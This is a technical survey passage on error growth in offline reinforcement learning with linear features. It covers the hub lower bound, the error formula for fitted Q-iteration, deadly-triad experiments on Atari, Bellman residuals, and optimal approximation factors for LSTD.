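For d = 100 and ρ = 0.005, each round reduces D to at most 28 per cent of its previous value. Repeating the procedure brings the loss as close to zero as the amount of data allows. If D starts at 1, the largest misfit is 0.005, and an analysis that uses only this number guarantees a loss of at most 0.15.

With many steps, we can impose the same condition on Q* in every state. The largest linear prediction in each state then equals the optimal value exactly, so the best linear function passes no error back to earlier steps. But an agent may still need exponentially many episodes to learn. Wang and colleagues show this by construction for ρ = 0, where the condition means that Q* is exactly linear. To find the best linear function efficiently, an agent would need a further assumption, such as nearly linear Bellman updates.

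## Error growth when learning from fixed data: theory and experiments, 2020 onward

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset. If it overestimates an action, it cannot take the action and correct the estimate, as an online agent can. It has to rely on its features to predict the values of state-action pairs missing from the data.

The concentrability bounds for fixed data require the data to contain every state-action pair that a policy may reach. Linear features seem to allow a weaker requirement, that the data contain pairs in every direction of feature space. This is enough in ordinary regression when the true function is linear. With plenty of data in every direction, least squares recovers all the weights and predicts accurately even for pairs that never occur in the data.

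Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating the value of even a single policy can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon H. This holds even when every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in the features and the data cover the feature directions as evenly as possible.

### A hub that the data never reach

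Let m be d/2. At each step the problem has m ordinary states and one extra state, called the hub. An agent in an ordinary state can jump, which takes it to the hub at the next step, or stay, which keeps it in the same state. Once it is in the hub, both actions keep it there. The agent to be evaluated starts in the hub.

Each of the d ordinary pairs has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the other ordinary pairs. The hub has the value 1/√m on each of the m jump features and 0 on the rest. The prediction for the hub is therefore the sum of the m jump weights, divided by √m, which is √m·w if all these weights equal w.

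At each step, the data distribution is uniform over the d ordinary pairs and never includes the hub. Ordinary states give a reward only at the last step, where it is +1 or −1 at random with mean r₀. The hub gives a fixed reward at every step, chosen so that its value is exactly √m times the value of a jump at the same step. Every policy's Q-function is therefore linear, because each ordinary pair has its own weight and the jump weights give the correct value for the hub.

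When d = 200 and H = 5, m is 100. If r₀ is 0.00001, the hub is worth 0.0001 at the last step. A jump one step earlier is also worth 0.0001, so the hub is worth 0.001 at that step. Each step back multiplies the value by 10, so the agent's starting position is worth exactly 1, whereas it is worth 0 if r₀ is 0.

In the data, the two cases differ only in the mean of the random rewards at the last step. Distinguishing a mean of 0.00001 from 0 takes on the order of ten billion samples, or (d/2)^H in general. An agent that could visit the hub could tell the cases apart in one step, because its first reward there is either 0.9 or 0.

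The problem has only 505 states and two actions. The exponential lower bounds in the previous sections rely on one good action or leaf being hidden among exponentially many. Here there is nothing to search for, and the difficulty comes entirely from extrapolating to a state outside the data.

#### Noise and misfit take the same path

Suppose the learner uses backward least squares with a million samples at the last step. Each ordinary pair gets about 5,000 of them, so each weight and the prediction for the hub have a standard deviation of 0.014. One step earlier, this prediction is the target for all the jump pairs. Their weights therefore share its error, and the new prediction for the hub multiplies that error by 10. After four steps the standard deviation is 141, for a value that is either 0 or 1. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows exponentially with H.

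Approximation error grows in the same way, as it did in the earlier sphere example. If the hub gives no reward and the ordinary states' last rewards have mean ε, the zero function fits all true values to within ε, but the estimate at the start is 100,000ε even with unlimited data. Each step multiplies an error in the regression targets by √m, whether it came from noise or from a poor fit.

Wang, Foster and Kakade also show that finding a good policy is no easier than estimating a policy's value. In their example, an agent first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, so to choose well it has to know whether the hard problem is worth more than 0.5.

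The required number of samples is still exponential in H in a variant of the problem where a single fixed policy collects all the data. This addresses the possible objection that no real policy would produce data that skip the hub. In the variant, the data include the hub but not the action that the evaluated policy takes there. Rewards are deterministic, only the transitions are random, and the only assumption is that the evaluated policy's Q-function is linear.

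The dataset in the original problem consists of separate transitions, drawn independently for each step. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that whole trajectories are enough for efficient evaluation if every policy's Q-function is linear and concentrability is bounded. The hard problem violates the concentrability condition because the hub has probability zero in the data.

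### The error of fitted Q-iteration as a sum of powers

For discounted problems, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, derived an exact formula for the error of fitted Q-iteration (FQI) when it evaluates a fixed policy π. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the features of the N recorded pairs. Let X′ hold the features of the pairs that follow, meaning the recorded next state together with the action that π would take there. The learner adds a small penalty λ on large weights, which statisticians call ridge regularisation, so each round computes

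θ_t = Λ⁻¹Xᵀ(r + γX′θ_{t−1})/N, with Λ = XᵀX/N + λI

Their formula assumes that Q^π is exactly linear, but the derivation also works with misspecification. Choose any weights θ* and write Q^π as φ·θ* + Δ, where Δ is the misfit at each pair. Let Δᵢ be the misfit at the i-th recorded pair, Δ′ᵢ the misfit at the pair that follows, and zᵢ the random part of the i-th transition, which is zero on average. The Bellman equation for Q^π then gives

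rᵢ + γx′ᵢ·θ* = xᵢ·θ* + Δᵢ − γΔ′ᵢ + zᵢ

Substituting this into the update gives

θ_t − θ* = γL(θ_{t−1} − θ*) + u

where

L = Λ⁻¹XᵀX′/N and u = Λ⁻¹[Xᵀ(z + Δ − γΔ′)/N − λθ*]

Each round multiplies the old error by γL and adds the same new error u. Starting from zero weights, the error after T rounds is

θ_T − θ* = (I + γL + (γL)² + … + (γL)^{T−1})u − (γL)^T θ*

The vector u contains the noise z, the misfit Δ and the regulariser's bias, and the same sum of powers multiplies all three. If θ* is the ordinary least-squares fit to Q^π on the recorded state-action pairs and λ is zero, then XᵀΔ = 0, so the misfit at those pairs contributes nothing. The remaining misfit term is γΔ′, which comes from the pairs that follow, where there may be little data.

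The matrix L depends on how the features of the next pairs relate to those of the recorded pairs. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, γL equals 6γ/5. If γL has an eigenvalue of 1.1, the part of the error in that direction grows by a factor of about 13,800 over 100 rounds. If all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, the sum converges to (I − γL)⁻¹u, which is the error of LSTD.

#### Two conditions that keep the powers bounded

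When the features are complete for the policy, the expected next prediction of any linear function is also linear in the features of the current pair. With plenty of data and λ near zero, the regression reproduces these expected next predictions exactly. Applying L replaces each prediction with an average of predictions at next pairs, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. The predictions from (γL)^t u are therefore at most γ^t times the largest prediction from u, and their sum over t is at most 1/(1−γ) times that largest prediction. The argument does not need linear rewards, so it covers problems where only the reward function causes the misfit.

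The other condition limits the shift between the recorded pairs and the next ones. Let C be the smallest number such that, for every choice of weights, the average squared prediction over the next pairs is at most C times the average over the recorded pairs. Neither averaging over next states nor the projection increases the error in the weighted norm, so γL multiplies the error by at most γ√C. If C is below 1/γ², the powers of γL shrink and the sum is at most 1/(1−γ√C).

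For on-policy data, C is 1 and the condition holds for every γ. In general, C must be below 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and below 1.02 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee therefore no longer applies if the next pairs have 3 per cent more weight than the recorded ones in even one direction, though FQI may still converge. In the finite-horizon hub problem, the corresponding number is about 100 per step.

The occupancy weights described earlier also enforce the condition. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) compute the occupancy with a discount β that may differ from γ. C is then at most 1/β, and the condition holds whenever β exceeds γ². A larger β makes the iteration contract faster but can make the weights more variable, and their controlled experiments illustrate this trade-off between contraction and coverage. Weighting cannot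 help in the hub problem because no hub pairs were recorded.

### Random features in a simulation

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with d = 100 features, γ = 0.99 and either 100 or 200 data points. They drew the features of each recorded pair and of its successor independently from a normal distribution. They set the rewards so that one weight vector satisfied the Bellman equation with no noise or misfit. They ran FQI for 100 rounds with a regulariser of 0.0001 or 0.001 and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

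The error grew exponentially with the number of rounds, and much faster with 100 data points than with 200. The size of L^t followed almost the same curve, as expected from the formula. There was no noise or misfit, so the growth came from the initial error and the regulariser's bias.

The simulation confirms the formula, but FQI is unstable in it only because there are few data points per feature. The recorded and next features are independent, so the entries of XᵀX′/N shrink toward zero as N grows. With 10,000 points, the eigenvalues of L would be at most about 0.1 in absolute value, and FQI would converge within a few rounds. Real successive states resemble each other, so their L does not vanish as the data grow, and the simulation can't be used to estimate its size.

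### Features from trained networks on six control tasks

The same authors then measured the growth on six standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and moving four simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. For each task they trained an agent with a standard deep learning method and evaluated its final policy. The features were the outputs of the last hidden layer of the agent's value network. The network estimates value as a weighted sum of these outputs, so the features should fit the policy's true values well.

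Each dataset contained a million samples from the evaluated policy. Some also contained 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behaviour, and others a million samples from one of four weaker policies. The researchers ran FQI and LSTD on each dataset and compared the estimates with the true values at 100 states that the evaluated policy visits. The table shows the root-mean-square error of LSTD, averaged over five repetitions.

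| Task | Average true value | Evaluated policy's data only | + 0.5 million random | + 1 million random | + 2 million random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.18 | 9.38 | 13.18 | 16.86 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.88 | 32.73 | 45.61 | 67.78 |
| Ant | 412 | 44.03 | 48.05 | 57.90 | 72.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.86 | 27.54 | 30.14 | 36.66 |

Adding data increased the error of every estimate. On Hopper the error rose almost eightfold, but only to about 5 per cent of the true value. On Walker2d it rose fivefold, to 20 per cent, and on HalfCheetah it rose by less than half, to under 4 per cent.

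FQI did much worse with data from weaker policies. Its error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, including all four on Ant, where the true values average 412. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues also tested whether FQI could tell the evaluated policy from the weaker one that supplied the extra data. Its error was smaller than the difference in value between the two policies in only five of the 24 combinations, four of them on HalfCheetah.

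The error did not consistently rise or fall with the quality of the added policy. On Walker2d it was 121 with the best of the four weaker policies, above 1,000 with the next, 43 with the third and above 1,000 with the worst. One would expect this pattern if the outcome depends on whether an eigenvalue of γL exceeds 1, which need not change smoothly with a policy's skill.

#### What the design can show

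They chose the regulariser λ separately for each case from five values between 0.1 and 10⁻⁸, and reported the result with the smallest true error. A practitioner who does not know the true values cannot do this, and the results varied strongly with λ once the data included random behaviour, so the reported errors are lower than a practitioner should expect. The data were also favourable, because at least a third of every dataset came from the evaluated policy. They note that importance weighting with the correct weights would have worked well on such data.

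They did not measure approximation error separately, but the table gives an upper bound on it for Hopper. With only the evaluated policy's data, LSTD found a linear function with an error of about 2.18 at the test states, so the best linear fit at those states has an error no larger than that. The error with 2 million random samples is therefore at least roughly eight times the best possible there.

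We can also rule out transition noise for the four simulated bodies. Their simulator and the evaluated policy are both deterministic, so every zᵢ in the formula is zero. If the values had been exactly linear and there had been almost no regularisation, LSTD should have been nearly exact on any mixture of data. Its errors must come mainly from misfit, or from a regulariser that was limiting the damage from misfit. For the same reason, the high variance across FQI runs on random tenths of a dataset must come from which pairs were in each sample.

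It is unclear how much of the increase came from bootstrapping. The network trained mostly on states that a competent agent visits, so its features may fit the policy's values poorly in the states that random behaviour reaches. If so, even an ordinary regression on the true values would lose accuracy at the test states in order to fit the new ones, as the fit for actions A and B did when the data weights changed. Separating the two effects requires running that regression on the same mixed data and comparing its error with FQI's.

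### Comparing FQI with the best fit in the class

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, had already made such a comparison on eight problems small enough to solve exactly. Their FQI computed exact Bellman updates for all state-action pairs, so there was no sampling error. They used neural networks with two hidden layers and varied the network size. For each size they measured the maximum error of FQI's final estimate and the maximum error of the same network fitted directly to Q*, and the difference between the two is the error that bootstrapping adds.

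With small networks, FQI often ended far from the best function that the network could represent. Larger networks reduced FQI's error, the error of the best fit, and the difference between them. The suggested reason is that FQI has to fit every estimate on its way to the solution, whereas a direct fit needs to fit only the last. This is again the gap between completeness and realizability, and it explains why extra capacity reduces FQI's error by more than it reduces the error of the best fit.

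Outright divergence occurred in only 0.9 per cent of the experiments. Moving the targets only a tenth of the way towards the new Bellman update each round slightly improved results for the two smallest networks but not for the others. With exact updates, the data distributions that spread their weight widely gave the highest returns. The learner saw every state in these problems, so this finding does not carry over to datasets with gaps.

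### Estimates beyond the possible range in Atari games

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for the same growth at a larger scale. The "deadly triad" is Sutton and Barto's name for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, on 57 Atari games with 336 settings per game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate did.

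No run diverged without limit, but value estimates left the possible range in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets from the network that it is updating. Computing the targets from an older copy of the network made this much rarer. Taking more steps before bootstrapping also helped. With plain Q-learning, 94 per cent of runs left the range with one-step targets and 21 per cent with ten-step targets, in line with the stronger contraction of n-step operators. Sampling some transitions much more often than others, which moves the data further off-policy, raised the rate for plain Q-learning from 52 to 77 per cent.

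Many estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Fixed linear features cannot do this once γL has an eigenvalue above 1, because the error in that direction keeps growing. A network can change its features during training. Adding a second learnable parameter that shifts both features reproduces the effect in the two-state divergence example. The estimates first grow as before, then converge to the correct value of zero.

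Larger networks behaved differently in the Atari study than in the exact experiments of Fu and colleagues. With plain Q-learning, value estimates left the normal range in 53 per cent of runs with the smallest networks and 67 per cent with larger ones, although the larger networks played better. The two sets of measurements are not quite comparable, because the Atari study treats an estimate of 90 as normal even when the true value is 5. Some runs with estimates near 1,000 also scored well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions correctly.

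### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why the Bellman residual on the data is an unreliable measure of an estimate's error, though it would be a convenient one because practitioners rarely know the true values. As the early bounds showed, an estimate that is too high everywhere can have an error 100 times its residual at γ = 0.99, because the errors at successive state-action pairs nearly cancel.

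When transitions are missing from the data, even zero Bellman error on the recorded ones does not limit the error in the value estimates. Suppose the only recorded transition leads from one state to another with reward 0, and all true values are zero. If γ is 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data, as does any other pair of numbers in the same ratio.

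Their experiments evaluated expert policies on five simulated bodies, using data from the expert or from increasingly noisy versions of it. They compared fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which is FQI for a fixed policy, with networks that minimise the Bellman residual directly. The table shows two of the tasks, with the residual as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value. At noise 0.5, half the actions were uniformly random and the rest were randomly perturbed.

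| Task and data | Residual minimisation: residual | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: residual | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, expert data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

As the data became less like the expert's, residual minimisation produced smaller residuals but larger value errors. FQE had residuals thousands of times larger but was more accurate on every off-policy dataset in the study. The tasks are deterministic, so residual minimisation's known need for two samples of the next state cannot explain its larger value errors.

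This does not contradict the earlier guarantee that a small residual implies a small error, because that guarantee requires a small residual at every state-action pair. In this experiment, FQE's value error was at most 0.40 of the average true value on all five tasks, whereas in the control tasks, FQI with frozen features often exceeded the true value several times over. FQE may have done better partly because its networks adapted their features to each new target, but the datasets also differed, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

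### A billion transitions and longer horizons

Much larger datasets have not solved the problem, which suggests that sampling error is not its main cause. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline methods on up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual dataset size, for four simulated robot tasks that require long sequences of actions. They simplified the tasks by giving the learner the exact state instead of images and by making sure that the data covered what it needed. Success rates still levelled off far below 100 per cent, and all the methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

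To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a problem called the combination lock. It has H states in a row, and in each state one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 at each step until it reaches the end. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that bootstraps only every 64 steps, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. Both methods require the network to represent the same optimal Q-function.

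The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer, and its value errors were larger. With 4,096 states, the value of the goal passes through about 4,096 successive fits in one-step learning and only 64 with the other learner. The experiment supports the view that errors accumulate over the horizon, but it doesn't show whether they add or multiply, since either would produce this ordering. On the robot tasks, longer returns before bootstrapping also improved the results substantially and sometimes raised the level at which they plateaued.

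Longer returns cause a problem when the data are fixed, because the rewards within the n steps depend on the actions of whoever collected the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear which policy the learned values describe. Suppose action A leads to a room where one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives nothing, while action B gives 0.6 at once. If the people who collected the data pressed the buttons at random, the average two-step return of A is 0.5, so the learner prefers B. One-step learning would value A at 1, ignoring the discount. This error occurs even without approximation, and more data would not remove it.

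*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general limit. A learner that scores only segments of fixed length may be unable to distinguish an optimal policy from a worse one, even in a simple deterministic problem with unlimited data. For instance, if a choice at the first step affects the reward only at the tenth, the rewards within a five-step segment are the same for both options. Connecting the segments requires a value estimate at the end of each, which brings back bootstrapping and its errors, though fewer successive fits are needed to carry the reward back to the choice.

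## The smallest possible error factor with fixed data, 2020 to 2026

A thousand times more data did not remove the errors in those robot experiments, but a better method might have. To find the limit for every method, we can assume that a learner has unlimited data from a fixed distribution and unlimited computation, so that only the approximation factor matters. LSTD's factor was 150 in the two-state problem at γ = 0.83, and the bounds so far don't show whether another method could have done better with the same data.

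### Few samples and many states

With on-policy data, LSTD's factor is at most 1/√(1−γ²), or 7.1 at γ = 0.99. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, replaced this bound with one that depends on the problem. For a single feature, let m be γ times the average of φ(s)φ(s′) over successive states, divided by the average of φ(s)². The factor is then at most

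√( 1 + (γ² − m²)/(1−m)² )

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.41 if the feature's values at successive states are unrelated (m = 0), and it peaks at 7.1 when m = γ². A constant feature has m = γ and a factor of 1, because LSTD then returns the average reward divided by 1−γ, which is the average of the true values and therefore the best constant. A learner can estimate m from its data, and therefore how large the factor may be in its own problem.

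The bound can be much smaller than the worst case. Mou and colleagues simulated random walks on two kinds of random graph. When edges joined vertices regardless of position, the bound stayed small even at γ = 0.99999, where the worst case, 1/√(1−γ²), is 224. When edges joined only nearby vertices, the bound grew with γ.

They also prove that no method can improve on this factor when there are far fewer samples than states. The result covers every learner that returns a linear function from n noisy samples, in the worst case over problems that look the same within the linear class. The number of states must exceed the number of features, d, by at least 12n²/ω, where ω is the fraction by which the squared error may fall short of the bound. For 1,000 samples and ω = 0.1, that means at least 120 million more states than features.

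With so many states, the same state almost never appears twice in the data. To do better than LSTD, the learner would have to chain transitions, using a sample that starts at state s′ to correct its target for a sample that ends at s′. If no state recurs, it can link samples only through their features, which LSTD already uses.

The limit disappears when samples far outnumber states. The learner can then estimate every transition, solve the Bellman equation exactly and project the solution onto the linear class, which gives a factor close to 1. With unlimited on-policy data, the best possible factor is therefore 1, and the larger factor in the classical bound comes from having too few samples.

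### Where LSTD's error comes from

The problem is harder for off-policy data, and Amortila and colleagues settled most of it in 2023. They study a process with a single action per state, which covers the Q-function of a fixed policy if each state-action pair is treated as a state.

Let P be the transition matrix and write the true function as Φθ_LS + Δ, where θ_LS is its least-squares fit under the data distribution μ and Δ is the remaining misfit. Least squares leaves no misfit in the direction of any feature, so ΦᵀDΔ = 0. Substituting this into the Bellman equation and multiplying by ΦᵀD gives

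Aθ_LS − γΦᵀDPΔ = ΦᵀDr, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ

LSTD solves Aθ_LSTD = ΦᵀDr. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

θ_LSTD − θ_LS = −γA⁻¹ΦᵀDPΔ

This is an equality, so it accounts for all of LSTD's extra error. The matrix P replaces the misfit at each state with the average misfit at the next state. Multiplying by ΦᵀD keeps the part of these averages that the features can represent, and A⁻¹ turns that part into a change in the weights.

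In the two-state problem with reward ρ and γ = 0.83, the least-squares weight is 0.2ρ, and the misfit is 0.8ρ in the first state and −0.4ρ in the second. Both states lead to the second, so the next state's misfit is always −0.4ρ, and its average product with the current state's feature is −0.6ρ. LSTD divides by A = 2.5 − 3γ, which is only 0.01 here, so this moderate misfit raises the weight by 0.83 × 0.6ρ/0.01 = 49.8ρ, to 50ρ.

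### Two quantities for the average error

Measured in the weighted norm, the extra error is at right angles to the misfit Δ, so Pythagoras' theorem combines them. Let Σ = ΦᵀDΦ, and let σ be the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2)AΣ^(−1/2), which is the least that this matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. LSTD's factor is at most

√( 1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)² )

The norm ‖ΠP‖_μ is the largest factor by which a transition followed by a projection can increase a function's average size. With on-policy data, it is at most 1. It grows when common states in the data lead to rare ones, because a function can be large in a rare state and still have a small average size. Normalising by Σ makes σ independent of the units of the features.

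In the two-state problem, ‖ΠP‖_μ is 1.34 and σ is 0.004, so the bound is 278. The actual factor in this norm is about 125. The bound is larger because it allows for the worst possible misfit, while the misfit here has to be orthogonal to the feature. With on-policy data at γ = 0.99, the bound can be as large as 99, far above the classical 7.1, so it is mainly informative off-policy.

#### Why a finite factor needs both

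Suppose all the data come from a state that has zero reward and leads to another state, which gives an unknown reward r between −1 and 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9, the value of the sampled state is 9r. A linear function can match this value exactly, so the best fit has zero error in the weighted norm. No learner can find that fit without knowing r, so the error factor is infinite for every method. ‖ΠP‖_μ is infinite too, because a function can be zero on the data and arbitrarily large in the unsampled state.

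A finite ‖ΠP‖_μ is still not enough. Amortila and colleagues construct a problem with five states at γ = 0.9. The data come from three states, which have zero reward and lead to one another and to two absorbing states with unknown rewards. The single feature is a weighted sum of two value functions, each computed with a reward of 1 in one absorbing state and 0 in the other. Every multiple of the feature that respects the limits on rewards is therefore a possible true value function. All of these possibilities produce the same data, so again no learner can find the right weight.

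In this problem the feature is positive in two of the sampled states and negative in the third, so that its average over the transitions into each unsampled state cancels. This keeps ‖ΠP‖_μ finite even though the usual concentrability coefficient is infinite. But A is zero. The feature is a value function for a process that pays nothing in the sampled states, so it equals γ times its own expected next value in each of them, and A averages the difference. (They found suitable transition probabilities by random search, since most choices would require negative data weights.)

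Nearly singular problems give finite but large error factors. Amortila and colleagues perturb the feature slightly and compare three processes that produce the same data but have positive, zero or negative unsampled rewards. If the rewards are zero, the zero function is exact, so a learner with a finite factor has to return it. Because the data are the same, the learner also returns zero in the other two processes, where its error is the whole value function even though the best linear fit is almost exact. This gives a lower bound on the factor of ‖Π(I − γP)‖_μ/σ − 1. The bound is within a factor of 2 of LSTD's upper bound once ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ exceeds 4, so in this regime no method improves on LSTD by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

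### Why the maximum norm needs only one

A small maximum error is a stronger assumption than a small average error, because it also limits the misfit in states without data. Let θ∞ be the best uniform fit and Δ its misfit, now at most ε in every state. The same subtraction gives

θ_LSTD − θ∞ = A⁻¹ΦᵀD(I − γP)Δ

An average over next states is at most ε in absolute value wherever the transitions lead, so every entry of (I − γP)Δ is at most (1+γ)ε. The size of ΠP no longer matters. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the factor is at most

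1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A)

where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A itself. This does depend on the scale of the features. In the two-state problem we have to halve them to 1/2 and 1, which reduces A from 0.01 to 0.0025, and the bound is 733. The actual factor is 150. The difference arises in the last step of the proof, which replaces the matrix ΦA⁻¹ΦᵀD with a bound on its size. Without that step, the bound is 1 + ‖ΦA⁻¹ΦᵀD(I − γP)‖∞, which is exactly 150 here.

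The lower bound for this norm builds on a 2020 example by Amortila, Jiang and Xie, a discounted counterpart of the hub problem in the previous section. All the data again come from a state that gives no reward and leads to a state with unknown reward r. Let γ be 0.9 and let the feature be 0.9 in the sampled state and 1 in the other. The true values are 9r and 10r, so the feature fits them exactly for every r. But the data contain no information about r, and A is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.9 × 1) = 0. This lower bound holds even with infinite data, whereas a learner could overcome the exponential lower bounds with enough samples.

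Changing the feature in the sampled state to 0.91 makes A equal to 0.0091. If r is 1, the best linear fit is off by 0.052 and the second state is worth 10, but if r is −1, that state is worth −10. Any estimate a learner returns for the second state is therefore wrong by at least 10 in one of the two cases, which is 191 times the error of the best fit. The upper bound on this factor for LSTD is 210. For γ of at least 0.7 and σ_min(A) of at most 1−γ, Amortila and colleagues prove a lower bound of 1/2 + γ/σ_min(A), which is within a factor of 2.5 of the upper bound.

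### When the data cover every state

In these examples the learner lacks data from some state. If the data include every state and the learner can tell the states apart, it can estimate all rewards and transitions, compute the true values and return their best linear fit, which gives a factor of 1 in both norms. In the two-state problem, half the data come from each state, so a learner that can tell the states apart avoids the factor of 150 that LSTD has there.

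Often the learner cannot tell states apart because it observes only their features, a situation called aliasing. Take a single feature that equals 1 everywhere, γ = 0.9, and two processes:

- In the one-off process, a first state pays 1 and leads to a second state, which pays nothing forever. The first state supplies 90 per cent of the data.
- In the steady process, every state pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing.

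In both processes, the learner observes a feature of 1 before and after every transition and a reward of 1 in 90 per cent of them. In the steady process, every state has a value of 9, which a constant represents exactly, so a learner has to return 9 to keep its error factor finite there. In the one-off process, the true values are 1 and 0. The best constant has a weighted error of 0.3, and the constant 9 has an error of 8.1, 27 times as large. LSTD also returns 9, and the upper bound on its error factor is 28.5.

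The error factor is large even if we set aside the infinite factor that a small error produces in the steady process, where an exact fit exists. A learner that compromises by returning about 4.9 has an error of 4.1 in both processes, which is 13.5 times the best fit's error in the one-off process.

With 99.99 per cent of the data from the first state, the average-norm factor rises from 27 to 900, so it can grow without limit even when the data cover every state. In the maximum norm, the factor approaches only 2/(1−γ) = 20 as the first state's share of the data approaches 100 per cent. The best constant for the one-off process is 1/2, which is off by 1/2 in both states, while the forced answer approaches 1/(1−γ) = 10.

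Amortila and colleagues prove that a learner can always achieve an error factor of 2/(1−γ) if the data cover every state. The learner treats each distinct feature vector as a state, estimates the rewards and transitions between these groups, and solves the resulting Bellman equation. This is the same method as state aggregation from the 1990s, with groups defined by the features, and it has the same error factor. The solution need not be linear in the features, and replacing it with its best uniform linear fit raises the guaranteed error factor to 1 + 2/(1−γ).

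| Data | What the learner observes | Best factor, average norm | Best factor, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some states missing | States or only features | about √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²) | about 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A) |
| Every state | Only features | about √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖_μ/σ)²) | 2/(1−γ) |
| Every state | States | 1 | 1 |

"About" means up to a constant, in the worst case over problems with the given values and for the ranges that the theorems cover. (The summary table in the paper prints 1/(2(1−γ)) where this one has 2/(1−γ), but the theorems prove the larger number.)

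Achieving the better factors takes many samples. The grouping method needs enough samples for every distinct feature vector, and with continuous measurements nearly every state has its own. With fewer samples, a learner is in the setting that Mou and colleagues analysed, where LSTD has the advantage of depending only on the features.

Some favourable cases fall between the rows of the table. If the data include every state their transitions lead to, a learner that observes states can find the exact values on the data, even if other states are missing. LSTD has a factor of 1 in the average norm if P maps every function orthogonal to the features to another function orthogonal to them, because ΦᵀDPΔ is then zero.

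### Estimators that use only feature averages

Besides Σ, LSTD and fitted Q-iteration use only two other averages from the data, the average product of each feature vector with the next one and the average product of features and rewards. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) determines when such estimators succeed, assuming the true function is exactly linear. Fitted Q-iteration needs every eigenvalue of γL, the matrix from the previous section, to be below 1 in absolute value, while LSTD needs only an invertible A. If A is singular, no estimator in a broad class that uses only such averages can succeed, even with infinite data.

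The two-state features at γ = 5/6 show why. With equal data from each state, A is zero. If both rewards are 0, the true weight is 0. If the rewards are −2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second, the true values are 1 and 2, so the true weight is 1. The average of feature times reward is zero in both problems, because 1 × (−2/3) and 2 × 1/3 cancel. The other two averages do not involve rewards, so an estimator that receives only these three averages cannot distinguish the problems, but a learner that sees the reward in each state can.

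Perdomo and colleagues show that the restricted estimators fail on every problem with a singular A. The lower bounds of Amortila and colleagues apply to all estimators, but only on specially constructed problems.

A nearly singular A also increases sampling error. In Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for LSTD, √(d/n) is multiplied by 1/σ², which is 62,500 for the two-state problem at γ = 0.83. They do not claim that the rate is optimal, so LSTD may need fewer samples than the guarantee suggests.

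### The square root in policy learning

Choosing a policy from fixed data adds another difficulty. The data usually come from reasonable behaviour and leave out the worst mistakes, so we can hope to match any policy that the data cover but cannot expect coverage of every policy. Golowich and Moitra study this setting in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a small inherent Bellman error ε_BE and call a comparison policy covered if, at each step, the recorded features extend far enough in the direction of that policy's average feature vector. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its loss relative to any covered policy is at most the policy's coverage coefficient times a polynomial in d and H times

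√ε_BE + 1/√n

For ε_BE = 0, this was the first guarantee that required coverage of only one policy. For positive ε_BE, the square root in the bound is surprising because the earlier bounds for fitted value iteration and online learning were proportional to ε_BE. If ε_BE = 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

The algorithm is pessimistic. It looks for the policy with the highest value under the least favourable model that is consistent with the data, so it has to evaluate particular policies. This requires the class to be nearly closed under T^π, while a small ε_BE ensures only that it is nearly closed under T. The two are related through a derivative. Let f(θ) be the expected largest prediction at the next state when the weights are θ. If the weights move slightly from θ towards θ + w, f changes at a rate equal to the expected next prediction of w under the policy that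 is greedy for θ. We can approximate that rate by

( f(θ + tw) − f(θ) ) / t

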